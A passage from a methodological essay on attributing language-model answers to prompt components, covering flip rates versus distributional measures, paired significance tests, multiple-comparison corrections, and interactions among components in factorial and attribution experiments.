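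Some flips are errors in the experimenter's software. Rastogi used a program to extract the chosen candidate from each free-text answer, and checked the results against a separate rule. In 17.1 per cent of the responses that could be checked, the program had recorded a candidate that the model had rejected. In one response, the model first chose option E and then explained why it had ruled out option A, but the program recorded A. Correcting this error reduced the number of significant comparisons from six to four, out of twelve. The program also recognised only four option letters, although one part of the experiment had six candidates. Fixing this made 134 of 155 unreadable answers readable.

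A parser error is especially harmful when it affects one edit more than another. For example, an edit that makes the model write more about a candidate may also make the parser more likely to record that candidate. Experimenters should therefore read a sample of the raw outputs for every edit, including the controls.

### Shifts that do not cross the boundary

If an edit lowers the probability of an answer from 0.95 to 0.85, the flip rate does not register it. Distributional measures do, because they compare all the probabilities before and after the edit. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) uses the total variation distance to measure how much an inserted word affects a model's answer. If $P_k$ and $Q_k$ are the probabilities of answer $k$ before and after the edit, the distance is

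$$\mathrm{TV}=\tfrac12\sum_k|P_k-Q_k|$$

which is 0.10 in this example. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which *Compared to What?* favours, compares both distributions with their midpoint $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}=\tfrac12\sum_k P_k\log_2\frac{P_k}{M_k}+\tfrac12\sum_k Q_k\log_2\frac{Q_k}{M_k}$$

It ranges from 0 to 1 and is about 0.02 here.

The experiment by Yang and colleagues with biographies of professors and nurses, which come from a collection called Bias-in-Bios, shows how much a flip rate can miss. The gender swap's excess of only 0.7 percentage points over paraphrasing might suggest that Qwen3-32B is practically unbiased. The researchers also measured the change $\Delta_i$ in the log-odds of "professor" and fitted

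$$\Delta_i=\beta d_i+\varepsilon_i$$

where $d_i$ is 1 if the edit turned a man into a woman and −1 if it did the reverse, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the remaining variation. The estimate of $\beta$ was about −0.5. Changing a man to a woman therefore multiplies the odds of "professor" by about 0.6, which would lower a probability of 50 per cent to 38 per cent.

The flip rate was low because few biographies were near the decision boundary. The log-odds had a standard deviation of roughly 15 to 20. If they followed a bell curve centred on zero, only 1.0 to 1.3 per cent of biographies would be close enough to the boundary for a shift of 0.5 to flip them. At log-odds of 15, the probability of "professor" is practically 1 both before and after the shift.

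The flip rate shows that the model would classify very few of these biographies differently, but a low flip rate alone does not show that the model ignores gender. The same shift in log-odds could change many more decisions on more ambiguous biographies, so anyone who plans to use the model on those needs the log-odds.

Small effects are also harder to detect with a flip rate when the sample is smaller. On 1,724 other biographies, Qwen3-8B's excess flip rate was 0.3 percentage points and no longer significant (p = 0.093), but the difference in JSD was still significant (p = 0.00002).

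Yang and colleagues tested this in simulations based on two Llama models' actual log-odds for 100 medical cases. They added random noise to represent a harmless edit, and the same amount of noise plus an extra random shift to represent a targeted edit. They ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of noise and shift and recorded how often each measure detected the extra shift. On the question about visiting a clinic, with moderate noise, JSD detected larger shifts almost every time, while the flip rate detected them only about 5 per cent of the time, as often as false alarms alone would produce.

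The simulations probably exaggerate the disadvantage of flip rates for two reasons. First, they calculated the distributional measures from exact probabilities but the flip rate from a single random answer drawn from each distribution, so the flip rate had sampling noise in addition to missing small shifts. Second, the extra shifts were equally likely to go in either direction, whereas removing the main evidence for an answer tends to shift probability away from that answer, which should cause more flips.

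*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) examines a test of whether explanations mention the words that affect a model's answer. A version of the test that used only flips predicted most of the variance in the results of the version that used probabilities. Flips may therefore be adequate for comparing whole models over many examples, even if they are too coarse to detect a small effect of one component.

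Felicio found that total variation distance tracks the flip rate better than Kullback-Leibler divergence, another common measure of the difference between distributions. Across 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models, the top token changed at a rate typically about 1.05 times the average total variation distance from the original. When Felicio compared pairs of compression methods across different models and texts, the method that changed the top token more often had the lower Kullback-Leibler divergence in 11 per cent of cases, and the lower total variation in 1 per cent. The ratio near one may not hold for prompt edits, which can shift the distribution in a consistent direction. But total variation is easy to interpret and useful to report alongside the flip rate.

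### When probabilities are missing or disagree with the answers

A provider may not reveal probabilities, and even when it does, they may not reflect the answer a user would see. Rastogi measured the effect of each edit both by reading the candidate chosen in a free-text answer and by forcing the model to reply with one letter and recording the probability of each letter. The two measures agreed on the direction of all six comparisons between the missing fact and an irrelevant sentence, but disagreed on four of the six comparisons between locations.

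The two measures, switches and probability change, disagreed most for the irrelevant sentence with six candidates. It caused far more switches at the rejected candidate than at the unmentioned one, but the average change in the edited candidate's probability was 0.026 lower at the rejected candidate. In the other three disagreements, the confidence interval for the difference in probability change included zero, so those may be due to chance.

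Rastogi tested three explanations for the conflict and found support for none of them, including the possibility that candidates with a high starting probability had little room to rise. The two readings did not cover the same items, which complicates the comparison. The probability reading failed completely on a reasoning model, because the model's first token always opened a block of reasoning instead of giving a letter. Asking for a bare letter may also be a slightly different task from asking for a choice with an explanation, and probabilities are more sensitive than flips only if they are the probabilities of the answer that matters.

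An experimenter who can't see a model's output probabilities can estimate them by running each prompt many times. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024) and *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) describe a method that works for any model that can be sampled. For categorical answers, the method has four steps.

1. Sample the same number of answers to the original prompt and to the edited one.
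2. Calculate the distance between the two sets of answer frequencies.
3. Pool the answers, divide them at random into two groups of the original size and calculate the distance again, many times over.
4. Take the share of random divisions with a distance at least as large as the measured one. This is the p-value.

The measured distance serves as the effect size. For free text, the method compares the answers by their embeddings instead.

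Estimating the probabilities by sampling instead requires many answers. To distinguish probabilities of 0.95 and 0.85 on a single prompt with 80 per cent power, an experimenter needs about 140 answers to each version. Combining many prompts helps, but only prompts whose answers vary contribute. In Yang and colleagues' test for sampling noise, 7 to 80 of the 100 medical cases had at least one dissenting answer among the 20 sampled across both versions, depending on the edit, question and model. Sampling at a temperature of 0 is useless for this purpose because the model then gives its top answer nearly every time.

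### Testing 30 flips against 20

To judge whether chance could explain the difference between the totals of 30 and 20, we also need to know for how many prompts both edits flipped the answer.

| Result for a prompt | 15 shared flips | 5 shared flips |
|---|---|---|
| Both edits flip the answer | 15 | 5 |
| Only the edit to A does | 15 | 25 |
| Only the edit to B does | 5 | 15 |
| Neither does | 65 | 55 |

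McNemar's test uses only the prompts in which exactly one edit flips the answer. If A and B were equally likely to flip answers, each such prompt would be like a coin toss between them. With 15 shared flips there are 20 of these prompts, and A wins 15. The probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

$$p=2\sum_{k=15}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\frac{1}{2^{20}}\approx0.04$$

With five shared flips, there are 40 such prompts, and A has the flip in 25 of them, which gives a p-value of about 0.15. The flip rates are the same in both cases, but the second case gives much weaker evidence that A's rate is higher.

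An interval is more informative than a p-value because it shows how large the difference could be. If $b$ prompts flip only for A and $c$ only for B, out of $n$, an approximate 95 per cent interval is

$$\frac{b-c}{n}\pm\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The interval for the difference is 1.5 to 18.5 percentage points with 15 shared flips, and −2.2 to 22.2 with five. The wider interval includes zero, but it also includes 20 points, so it does not show that A and B have the same flip rate.

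If the experimenter had edited A in 100 prompts and B in 100 others, the interval would be −1.9 to 21.9. Using the same prompts for both edits narrows the interval when the edits tend to flip the same prompts. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined 40 comparisons between models and found that McNemar's test typically needed less than half as many cases as a formula for separate samples. Pairing reduces the number of cases needed by a factor of roughly $1/(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the paired results. In our example, the correlation is 0.49 with 15 shared flips, so pairing cuts the number of prompts needed about in half. With five shared flips, the correlation is slightly negative, so pairing doesn't reduce the number.

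A small p-value is evidence against chance, but the edit to A may still have flipped more answers because it was longer or stronger than the other edit. Each component therefore needs its own paraphrase control. An experimenter can then compare the two excess flip rates with a bootstrap, which can handle four sets of answers, unlike McNemar's test. Each round draws 100 prompts at random from the original 100, allowing repeats and keeping all the answers for each prompt together, then recalculates the difference between the excess rates. After 1,000 or more rounds, the middle 95 per cent of these differences form the confidence interval.

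### Many components and few trials

A p-value of 0.04 is less convincing if A and B are only two of many components. A client's profile with 18 fields allows 153 pairwise comparisons. If all the fields had the same true flip rate, about eight comparisons would still give p-values below 0.05 by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.0003. If an explanation had named A as the most important field before the experiment, we would need only the 17 comparisons with A, and the threshold would be 0.003. The p-value of 0.04 in our example is above both thresholds. With 200 prompts and the same proportions, it would be 0.002, which is low enough for 17 comparisons but not for 153.

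Rastogi used the Holm correction, which is slightly less strict. It tests the smallest of $m$ p-values against $0.05/m$, the next against $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. With six candidates, supplying the missing fact at the rejected candidate caused a switch in 32 items where the irrelevant sentence did not, and the reverse happened in 15. The p-value was about 0.02 before correction and 0.149 after.

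Running each edit more than once reduces the noise from random answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. With $n$ prompts and $K$ samples of each, the variance of an average difference is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_{\text{data}}^2+\frac{\sigma_{\text{prediction}}^2}{K}\right)$$

In paired comparisons of models, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. If its variance were twice as large, taking five samples per prompt would reduce the standard error by about a third, but no number of samples could reduce it by more than 42 per cent. Reducing it further would require more prompts. The bootstrap should still resample whole prompts, because the five answers to each prompt are not independent results.

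Pawar and colleagues ran too few trials per field (three) to rank the fields of one client. Suppose that changing field A flips the answer with probability 0.6 and changing field B does so with probability 0.4, independently in each trial. After three trials of each, A will have the higher score only 54 per cent of the time, while the scores will tie 28 per cent of the time and B will be ahead 18 per cent. Even the most extreme result, three flips for A and none for B, has a p-value of 0.10 in Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions.

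Pawar and colleagues used a temperature of 0, which produces less random noise than this but also means that the second and third runs add little information to the first. An operator would learn more by trying three different replacement values than by running the same edited profile three times.

### Average rankings and rankings for one prompt

Even a reliable difference between flip rates describes the whole collection of prompts and may not hold for a particular one. In the example with 15 shared flips, only A produces a flip on 15 prompts, only B does on five, and the two have the same result on the other 80. With five shared flips, the counts are 25 for A alone and 15 for B alone. An operator who assumed from A's higher flip rate that A would outperform B on every prompt would often be wrong.

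The adviser experiment shows the same contrast. The fields that the models named most often were generally those with the highest average necessity scores, but the order within a single response matched that client's scores much less closely. Part of the gap is statistical, because averaging over many clients reduces noise and a correlation over only three named fields is unstable. The rest may arise because the models' explanations reflect which fields usually matter rather than which ones mattered for that client.

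Averages can also mislead when they cover different prompts at different ranks. When Pawar and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rank all the risk categories in 40 prompts, the mean necessity score rose from 0.202 for the third-ranked category to 0.667 for the fourth. This rise may not reflect a serious mistake in the ranking. Prompts with only three risky segments have no fourth one to delete, so the two means may come from different prompts, with different margins.

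An operator deciding which fields to monitor needs the ranking averaged over prompts like those the system will receive. Someone investigating one client's recommendation needs many varied edits to that client's profile. If 20 edits to the age flip the recommendation 12 times and 20 to the income flip it six times, Fisher's test still gives a p-value of 0.11, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

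## Components that duplicate, depend on or block one another

Editing one component while the others stay in place can make two components that do the same job both appear irrelevant. It can also make each of two components appear to be the whole cause when the answer requires both.

### Three rules with every component present

A hypothetical model recommends a retirement specialist according to one of three rules. In these rules, A is the occupation "retired", B is an age over 60 and C is a large pension. The client's profile initially contains every component in the rule, so the model recommends the specialist. Each edit then deletes one or more fields from the profile.

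| Rule | Single deletions that flip the answer | Components that suffice alone | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | None | A, B | 1/2, 1/2 |
| A and B | A, B | None | 1/2, 1/2 |
| A or (B and C) | None | A | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |

Under "A or B", either the age or the occupation is enough on its own, so each has a necessity score of 0 and a sufficiency score of 1. An experimenter who deleted one field at a time would conclude that neither mattered, although deleting both changes the recommendation.

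Under "A and B", by contrast, deleting either field flips the answer. Each field therefore has a leave-one-out score of 1, and the scores add up to 2, although deleting both fields changes the answer only once. A reader might conclude that being retired was enough to get the specialist, but a client who retired at 45 would not get one.

A component's Shapley value is its average effect over every order of adding the components. With two components, each has a value of one half whether either one is enough to produce the output or both are needed. Shapley values therefore can't show whether two components duplicate each other or depend on each other.

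Under the rule "A or (B and C)", the three components can be added in six orders. Adding A produces the recommendation in four of them, all except the two in which B and C both come first, so A's value is 4/6. Adding B produces it only in the order C, B, A, and adding C only in the order B, C, A, so each has a value of 1/6. Yet deleting the top-ranked A from the full profile doesn't change the recommendation, because B and C remain. Deleting B and C together doesn't change it either, because A remains. The recommendation changes only if A is deleted along with at least one of the others. A test that deleted only A would count against the ranking, even though A has the most influence across all combinations.

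Components can also block one another. If a prompt asks for an answer in French and a later sentence tells the model to ignore that request, the model may answer in English. Deleting the French request changes nothing, but deleting the later sentence changes the answer to French. Deleting both gives English, so the later sentence has a flip rate of 1 only because the French request is there. In the jigsaw prompt, the instruction to give a smaller number similarly seemed to have no effect until another component was deleted.

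### Necessary and sufficient causes

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give exact definitions of necessary and sufficient causes. Let $x$ mean that a component is present and $y$ that the model gives the answer in question, with a prime for the opposite. A subscript marks what someone sets by intervention. The probabilities of necessity and of sufficiency are

$$\mathrm{PN}=P(y'_{x'}\mid x,y)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{PS}=P(y_x\mid x',y')$$

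The probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that the answer would have disappeared without the component, given that both occurred. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the probability that adding the component would have produced the answer, given that both were absent.

A component's probability of necessity depends on the mix of cases. Suppose a client gets the specialist under the rule "A or (B and C)", and each component is independently present in half of all profiles. Among profiles that contain A, the four combinations of B and C are equally common, and deleting A changes the outcome in three of them. A's probability of necessity is therefore 3/4, but deleting A has no effect when B and C are both present.

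PS also differs from the sufficiency score $S(c)$, which is measured with all the other changeable components removed. Without A and C, B doesn't lead to the specialist recommendation, so $S(B)=0$. But half of the profiles that lack B and don't lead to the recommendation contain C, and adding B to those produces it, so B's PS is 1/2.

A person can't both take and not take an aspirin for the same headache, so researchers see only one of the two outcomes. With a deterministic language model, they can run both versions of a prompt. If the model samples its answers, however, they usually can't tell what the same random draw would have produced with the other version. If an answer has a probability of 0.9 with a component and 0.6 without it, Tian and Pearl's formulas put PN between $(0.9-0.6)/0.9=0.33$ and $0.4/0.9=0.44$. PN is exactly 0.33 under their assumption of "no prevention", which here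 means that adding the component never turns the answer into a different one. Blocking can violate this assumption. For instance, the request for French prevents an English answer whenever the later sentence is missing.

Philosophers call a case such as "A or B" overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that neural network research systematically misses causes in such cases because it relies on a counterfactual theory of causation, in which an event depends on a cause if the event would not have happened without that cause. David Lewis, who formalised this theory, accepted that such dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary. Mueller mainly discusses interventions on a model's internal parts, but the argument applies equally to prompts. If a second component could have produced the same answer, a flip rate of zero is weak evidence that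 the first had no influence.

### A duplicate in the weights

Sometimes a prompt component duplicates information the model learned in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a passage stating that a function called df.append() works in version 1 of pandas, a data analysis library. If the model already learned this, it can give the same answer without the passage. The rule is again "A or B", but B is in the model's weights, so editing the prompt can't remove it.

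A leave-one-out score can fall sharply once the model has learned the fact in the passage. If removing the passage lowers the probability of the answer from 0.95 to 0.20 before then, the score is 1.56. Afterward, removing it might lower the probability only from 0.97 to 0.93, which gives a score of 0.04. That is close to the score of an irrelevant passage, even though the passage supports the answer just as well as before.

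Outsiders rarely know what a model learned in training, so Trinh and colleagues controlled this by fine-tuning models, or training them further, on a collection of cybersecurity documents. With no passages in the prompt, fine-tuning raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 42.2 to 76.6 per cent and Qwen3-8B's from 53.8 to 96.8 per cent. For each of 1,987 questions, the researchers then chose three relevant passages from the fine-tuning documents and three from a collection not used in fine-tuning, and had GPT-4o join the six into one document.

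They evaluated attribution methods with four metrics.

- The base-model score measures whether the top-ranked passages were useful before fine-tuning. It combines the share of the accuracy gain from the full document that these passages provide alone with the share that disappears when they are removed.
- Consistency is the agreement between a method's rankings before and after fine-tuning, with most of the weight on the top ranks.
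- Preservation is the harmonic mean of the base-model score and consistency.
- Source separation is the share of passages that a method correctly labels as coming from the fine-tuning documents or from the other collection. Guessing gives 0.5.

The table shows each method's average over three models and, where it applies, over the top one, two and three passages.

| Method | Base-model score | Consistency | Preservation |
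|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| TokenShapley | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| AttriBoT | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| TracLLM | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

TracLLM has the best base-model score, possibly because it also measures how much a passage contributes by itself. That measurement reveals duplicated passages that a leave-one-out score would miss. TokenShapley compares the model's internal representations of the response and the context. Its scores changed only slightly after fine-tuning, while the scores of the other three methods, which use the probability of the response, fell.

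Consistency was very low. TracLLM averaged 0.36, while two random orders of six passages would score about 0.32. The experiment had no control in which the model was fine-tuned on unrelated documents. That might also have reordered the passages, so it is unclear how much of the change is due to the new knowledge.

It is also debatable whether a ranking should stay the same after the model has learned a passage's content. Trinh and colleagues reason that a passage that supports the answer still supports it. But the model's output now depends less on the passage, so a score meant to measure that dependence should fall. Low consistency is a bigger problem for someone choosing passages to cite as evidence than for someone asking what would change the answer.

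No method exceeded 0.52 on source separation. None was designed for it, so the researchers had to derive labels from the scores, for instance by labelling a passage as new information if it had more than an equal share of the total. A single score isn't enough to make this distinction, because a value near zero may mean that the passage is irrelevant or that the model had already learned its content. The reference labels are also imperfect, since they record which collection a passage came from. A passage from outside the fine-tuning documents may still repeat something the model learned in its original training.

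An operator can check for this problem by asking the question without any passages. If the answer stays the same, low scores don't show that the passages are irrelevant. The operator can also replace the fact in the passage with a false one, because a model that reads the passage may give an answer based on the false fact.

People with access to a model's internals can also train classifiers to detect which source an answer came from. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, created prompts in which the answer was available from only one source. They removed a name from the passage if the model could recall it from memory and left it in otherwise. Small classifiers trained on the model's activations distinguished the two sources with a score of up to 0.96 out of 1, while classifiers given only the text reached at most 0.68, so the activations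 evidently contain information about the source. But the training data excludes the overdetermined case, in which the passage and the weights supply the same answer, and that case has no correct label against which to check the classifier.

### 8,192 ways to ask for three plus two

A factorial experiment tests every combination of a set of components. Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026) ran one in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*. Each prompt contained one of seven instructions or none, then any selection of ten worked examples, and ended with "3+2=". Five of the examples were correct and five were wrong, such as "2+2=3", which gave $8\times2^{10}=8{,}192$ possible prompts. They ran each prompt once on Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B, and divided the probability of "5" as the next token by its probability after "3+2=" alone.

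They then fitted a regression in which each component adds a fixed amount to this ratio. Individual components explained 72 per cent of the variance for Mistral-7B and 77 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B. Even with figures this high, interactions can matter and testing one component at a time can be inadequate, as the three rules about the retirement specialist show. If we list every combination of their components and fit the same kind of regression, individual components explain 67 per cent of the variance for "A or B", 67 per cent for "A and B" and 73 per cent for "A or (B and C)". A regression can therefore fit this well even when no single deletion from the full prompt flips the answer.

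The fit can also be poor for a particular prompt. The ratio for the bare sum is 1 by definition, but the regression predicts 1.60 for Mistral-7B and 3.32 for GPT-OSS-20B. For GPT-OSS-20B with the instruction "Pretend you're a math expert" and the five wrong examples, it predicts −1.29, which is impossible for a ratio of probabilities. Sampling noise can't explain the errors, because the researchers read the probabilities directly from the model.

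Adding interactions among up to four examples raised the explained share to between 78 and 86 per cent, depending on the model and the fitting method. One of these methods selected several interactions between two wrong examples, and most were positive (11 of 14 for Mistral-7B and 7 of 9 for GPT-OSS-20B). Two wrong examples therefore usually did less harm together than the sum of their separate effects, so they partly duplicated each other. Someone who deleted only one of several wrong examples would tend to underestimate their combined harm.

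Lauziere and colleagues also compared the regression coefficients with Shapley values and found correlations of 0.969 and 0.997. Both measures are averages over the same 8,192 results. The agreement, which they regard as validation, shows that the two ways of averaging rank the components similarly, but it provides no evidence about the effect of removing a component from any one prompt.

The instruction to pretend to be an expert lowered the ratio for GPT-OSS-20B by 3.06 on average, slightly more than "Ignore what I say next" did. The model may have become worse at arithmetic, or it may have started its reply with a word instead of a digit. A measure based only on the next token can't distinguish between the two.

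### Five parts of an agent

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components that developers add to AI agents' prompts: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection (an instruction to the agent to evaluate its own work after each step). The agents answered 100 questions from HotpotQA, and Liu scored the answers by F1, which measures their word overlap with the correct answers.

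Adding reflection to tool use lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 0.284 to 0.212 but raised the 70-billion-parameter version's score from 0.369 to 0.441. The table uses the published scores to compare each component's effect when added to tool use alone with its leave-one-out score in the full set of five. A positive number means the component helped.

| Component | 8B, with tool use alone | 8B, in the full set | 70B, with tool use alone | 70B, in the full set |
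|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | −0.080 | −0.003 | +0.030 | −0.033 |
| Memory | −0.104 | −0.044 | +0.043 | −0.062 |
| Structured reasoning | −0.067 | +0.068 | +0.022 | −0.011 |
| Reflection | −0.072 | 0.000 | +0.072 | −0.057 |

For the larger model, each of the four components helps when added to tool use alone but hurts in the full set. Someone relying on leave-one-out scores would remove all four, but that would give 0.369, almost the same as the full set's 0.372. For the smaller model, structured reasoning hurts in one setting and helps by the same amount in the other.

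Much of this may be noise, because the table comes from a single run of each combination. When Liu repeated some combinations ten times on the smaller model, adding memory to tool use lowered the score by only 0.006, compared with 0.104 in the table. Reflection still lowered the score, from 0.233 to 0.193 (p = 0.008). Nobody repeated the runs on the larger model, so the reversal between sizes is plausible but unconfirmed. The two models also differ in training, and Liu compressed the larger one to run it.

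Tool use has by far the largest effect. The average score was 0.204 with it and 0.043 without it, partly because the tool instructions also contain the command for submitting an answer. The other components depend on tool use, as in the "A and B" rule, because good planning helps little if the agent can't submit its answer. For the smaller model, a regression on individual components explained 91.6 per cent of the variance, but tool use alone accounts for about 86 per cent. The high total is therefore weak evidence about whether the other four components interact.

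Liu concludes that developers can't reliably build an agent by adding the most helpful component at each step. On GSM8K's mathematics problems, an agent with only tool use had an accuracy of 0.22, and the best combination, which added structured reasoning and reflection, reached 0.43. Liu argues that a step-by-step search would stop at tool use because adding any one other component lowers accuracy, but in the paper's own results, adding reflection raised it to 0.33. The search would apparently have reached the best combination by adding structured reasoning next.

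The ranking of combinations also depended on how the components were worded. Tool use alone beat the full set in all three rewordings, but the rankings of six combinations correlated at only 0.14 to 0.49 between versions. A factorial experiment with one wording per component can therefore still give a ranking that doesn't hold under another wording.

### Searching for a joint set

A prompt with dozens of tokens or sentences has too many combinations to test them all. *JoPA* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) searches for a small set whose joint removal changes the original response the most. In its example prompt, "Write a story about the doctor and his patient", removing either noun alone changes little because the model can infer it from the other, so a method that removes one word at a time may rank "his" first.

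Their algorithm looks for the $k$ tokens whose masking makes the original response least probable.

1. It computes the gradient once and masks the $k$ tokens with the largest values.
2. It picks one masked and one unmasked token at random, favouring tokens with large gradients, and swaps them.
3. It keeps the swap if the original response becomes less probable, and otherwise reverses it.
4. It repeats the swapping for a fixed number of rounds.

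The table shows the average probability of a token in the original response after masking three prompt tokens, as a fraction of its probability before masking. Lower numbers mean the masked tokens mattered more. Captum is a tool that scores tokens by removing them one at a time.

| Model and prompts | Random | Captum | JoPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, general instructions | 0.842 | 0.602 | 0.549 |
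| Llama-2, news | 0.944 | 0.910 | 0.604 |
| Llama-2, counselling | 0.958 | 0.760 | 0.701 |
| Vicuna, general instructions | 0.891 | 0.654 | 0.589 |
| Vicuna, news | 0.891 | 0.376 | 0.317 |
| Vicuna, counselling | 0.972 | 0.811 | 0.783 |

The joint search helped a lot for Llama-2 on news. In the other five rows its advantage was between 0.03 and 0.07, and we would expect some advantage because the algorithm minimises the quantity that the table reports. Chang and colleagues also measured how similar the new responses were in meaning to the original ones. JoPA and Captum were nearly equal on Vicuna, with similarities of 0.772 and 0.775 on news. Scoring tokens one at a time apparently identified most of the important ones in these prompts.

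Exact duplicates could also make the search fail. Suppose A and B are perfect substitutes and the first step masks neither. Swapping A into the masked set doesn't lower the probability, because B is still in the prompt, so the algorithm reverses the swap and never masks both. It can find the doctor and the patient only if masking one of them already lowers the probability a little, or if the gradient selects one of them at the start. Chang and colleagues prove that after enough rounds no single swap can improve the set, but two simultaneous swaps still might.

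### When to test groups

A full factorial experiment doubles in size with each added component, so it is feasible for an agent's five components but not for the adviser profile's 18 fields. Deleting each field alone and each pair of fields would take 171 edited runs, and adding every trio would bring the total to 987.

A much quicker check, which takes only one extra edited prompt, is to delete the few highest-ranked components together and compare the effect with the sum of their separate effects. If the output needs either A or B, deleting both has an effect of 1, while the separate effects add up to 0. If it needs both A and B, the joint effect is again 1, but the separate effects add up to 2. A joint effect clearly larger than the sum therefore suggests duplication, and a smaller one suggests dependence. A joint effect equal to the sum is some evidence against both, but duplication in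 one pair can offset dependence in another. The check works better with probabilities than with flips, because two small shifts can add up to a flip even when the components don't interact.

An operator investigating one recommendation should use this check when the top-ranked field has a low flip rate and other fields carry similar information. For the retired client, those fields are occupation, age and pension. If deleting all three changes the recommendation, the operator can restore them one at a time to see which are enough to bring back the original. Deleting a group removes more text than deleting one field and makes the profile more unusual, so as a control the operator should delete an equally long group of low-ranked fields.

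A full factorial experiment is worthwhile when there are few components and many decisions depend on them, as with an agent's standing instructions. It also uses runs efficiently, because every run helps estimate the average effect of every component. With five components there are 32 combinations, and each effect compares the 16 runs that include the component with the 16 that don't. With many components, testing random subsets, as ContextCite does, is more practical. The experimenter can add terms for a few plausible interactions to the regression, but must choose them in advance or correct for having searched through many.

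### One table of answers, several mechanisms

Even a complete factorial experiment shows only which answer a model gives for each combination of components. Two models that both follow "A or B" could work differently inside. One might evaluate the occupation and the age separately and combine the results, while the other might use the age only if the occupation is missing. When the profile includes both fields, the age contributes only to the first model's recommendation, yet every deletion gives the same result in both models. Liu therefore leaves open why agent components interfere with one another, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't explain how the model generates its response.

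Interventions on a model's internals can help to distinguish such cases, but they have a related difficulty. Mueller illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, since the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved. Similarly, a command planted in a prompt could activate a feature that makes the model ignore it. Deleting the command would then leave the answer unchanged, even though the model processed the command in producing that answer.

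A search that keeps only the internal parts that affect the output can therefore miss intermediate steps. Earlier researchers had studied how Pythia-70M, a very small language model, continues a numbered list. They found a feature that promotes the next item but nothing that explained how that feature arose. Mueller repeated the search, this time looking for parts that affect the feature's activation instead of the model's output, and found a chain from features for individual numbers, through features for sequences of numbers, to features for increasing sequences.
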